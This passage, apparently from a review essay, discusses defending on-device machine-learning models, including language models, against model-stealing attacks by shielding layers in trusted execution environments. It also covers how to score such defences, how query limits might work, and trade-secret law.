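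They consider their recommendations general enough for other tasks, and most of them are, since stating a threat model or publishing code makes sense for any model. The scores need more adjustment. For a system that predicts a vehicle's path, the natural measure is the error in metres, so an evaluator would have to restate the five-point margin as a distance. The same query budget would also give an attacker much more information from a model that labels every pixel of a picture than from one that gives the whole picture one label.

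Language models raise a further difficulty. Oliynyk and colleagues cite a study in which researchers fine-tuned open models to imitate ChatGPT. The copies picked up its style but were much less reliable on facts, so a test that rewarded similar-sounding answers would have overrated them. *TEESlice* extends the split-first design to large language models using LoRA, a method that trains small additions to a fixed network. This suits the design because the large public part never changes. The reasoning about the exposed weights is the same for language models as for images, which is another advantage over evidence from image tests alone.

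### Full shielding as the target

Full shielding may also be the wrong target, because an attacker can copy a model from its outputs alone. Jagielski and colleagues made a good copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier this way, although their attacker saw probabilities. A scheme that matched full shielding would still allow a similar theft if the device returned the same outputs. Zhang and colleagues treat full shielding as the best protection partial shielding can offer, which is true by construction. Zhou and colleagues more cautiously call their full-shielding score an empirical reference point, with no guarantee of ideal protection.

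Comparing partial shielding with full shielding suits a company that has decided to put its model on users' devices and wants to know what it gives up by moving some layers out of the TEE. A company that is still deciding whether to ship the model needs to know how well an attacker does against full shielding, with a generous query budget and the best attack available. If that attacker can make a good enough copy, better shielding won't help, and the company would have to limit queries, change the training or keep the model on its own servers. Limiting queries is difficult on a phone because, although a TEE could in principle count them, an honest user of a photo app may classify thousands of pictures.

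Legal protection may not make up for incomplete shielding. According to Oliynyk and colleagues, current law protects models as trade secrets, and that protection ends once a model leaks. The company therefore has to judge beforehand whether theft would be worth the attacker's effort, by comparing the cost of stealing the model with the cost of building a similar one. Some researchers have reported what they paid for queries to commercial services, but that leaves out the cost of training the substitute and finding a suitable architecture. Oliynyk and colleagues regard the price of creating a model from scratch as an open question, so for now a company would have to use its own estimate of what its model cost to build.
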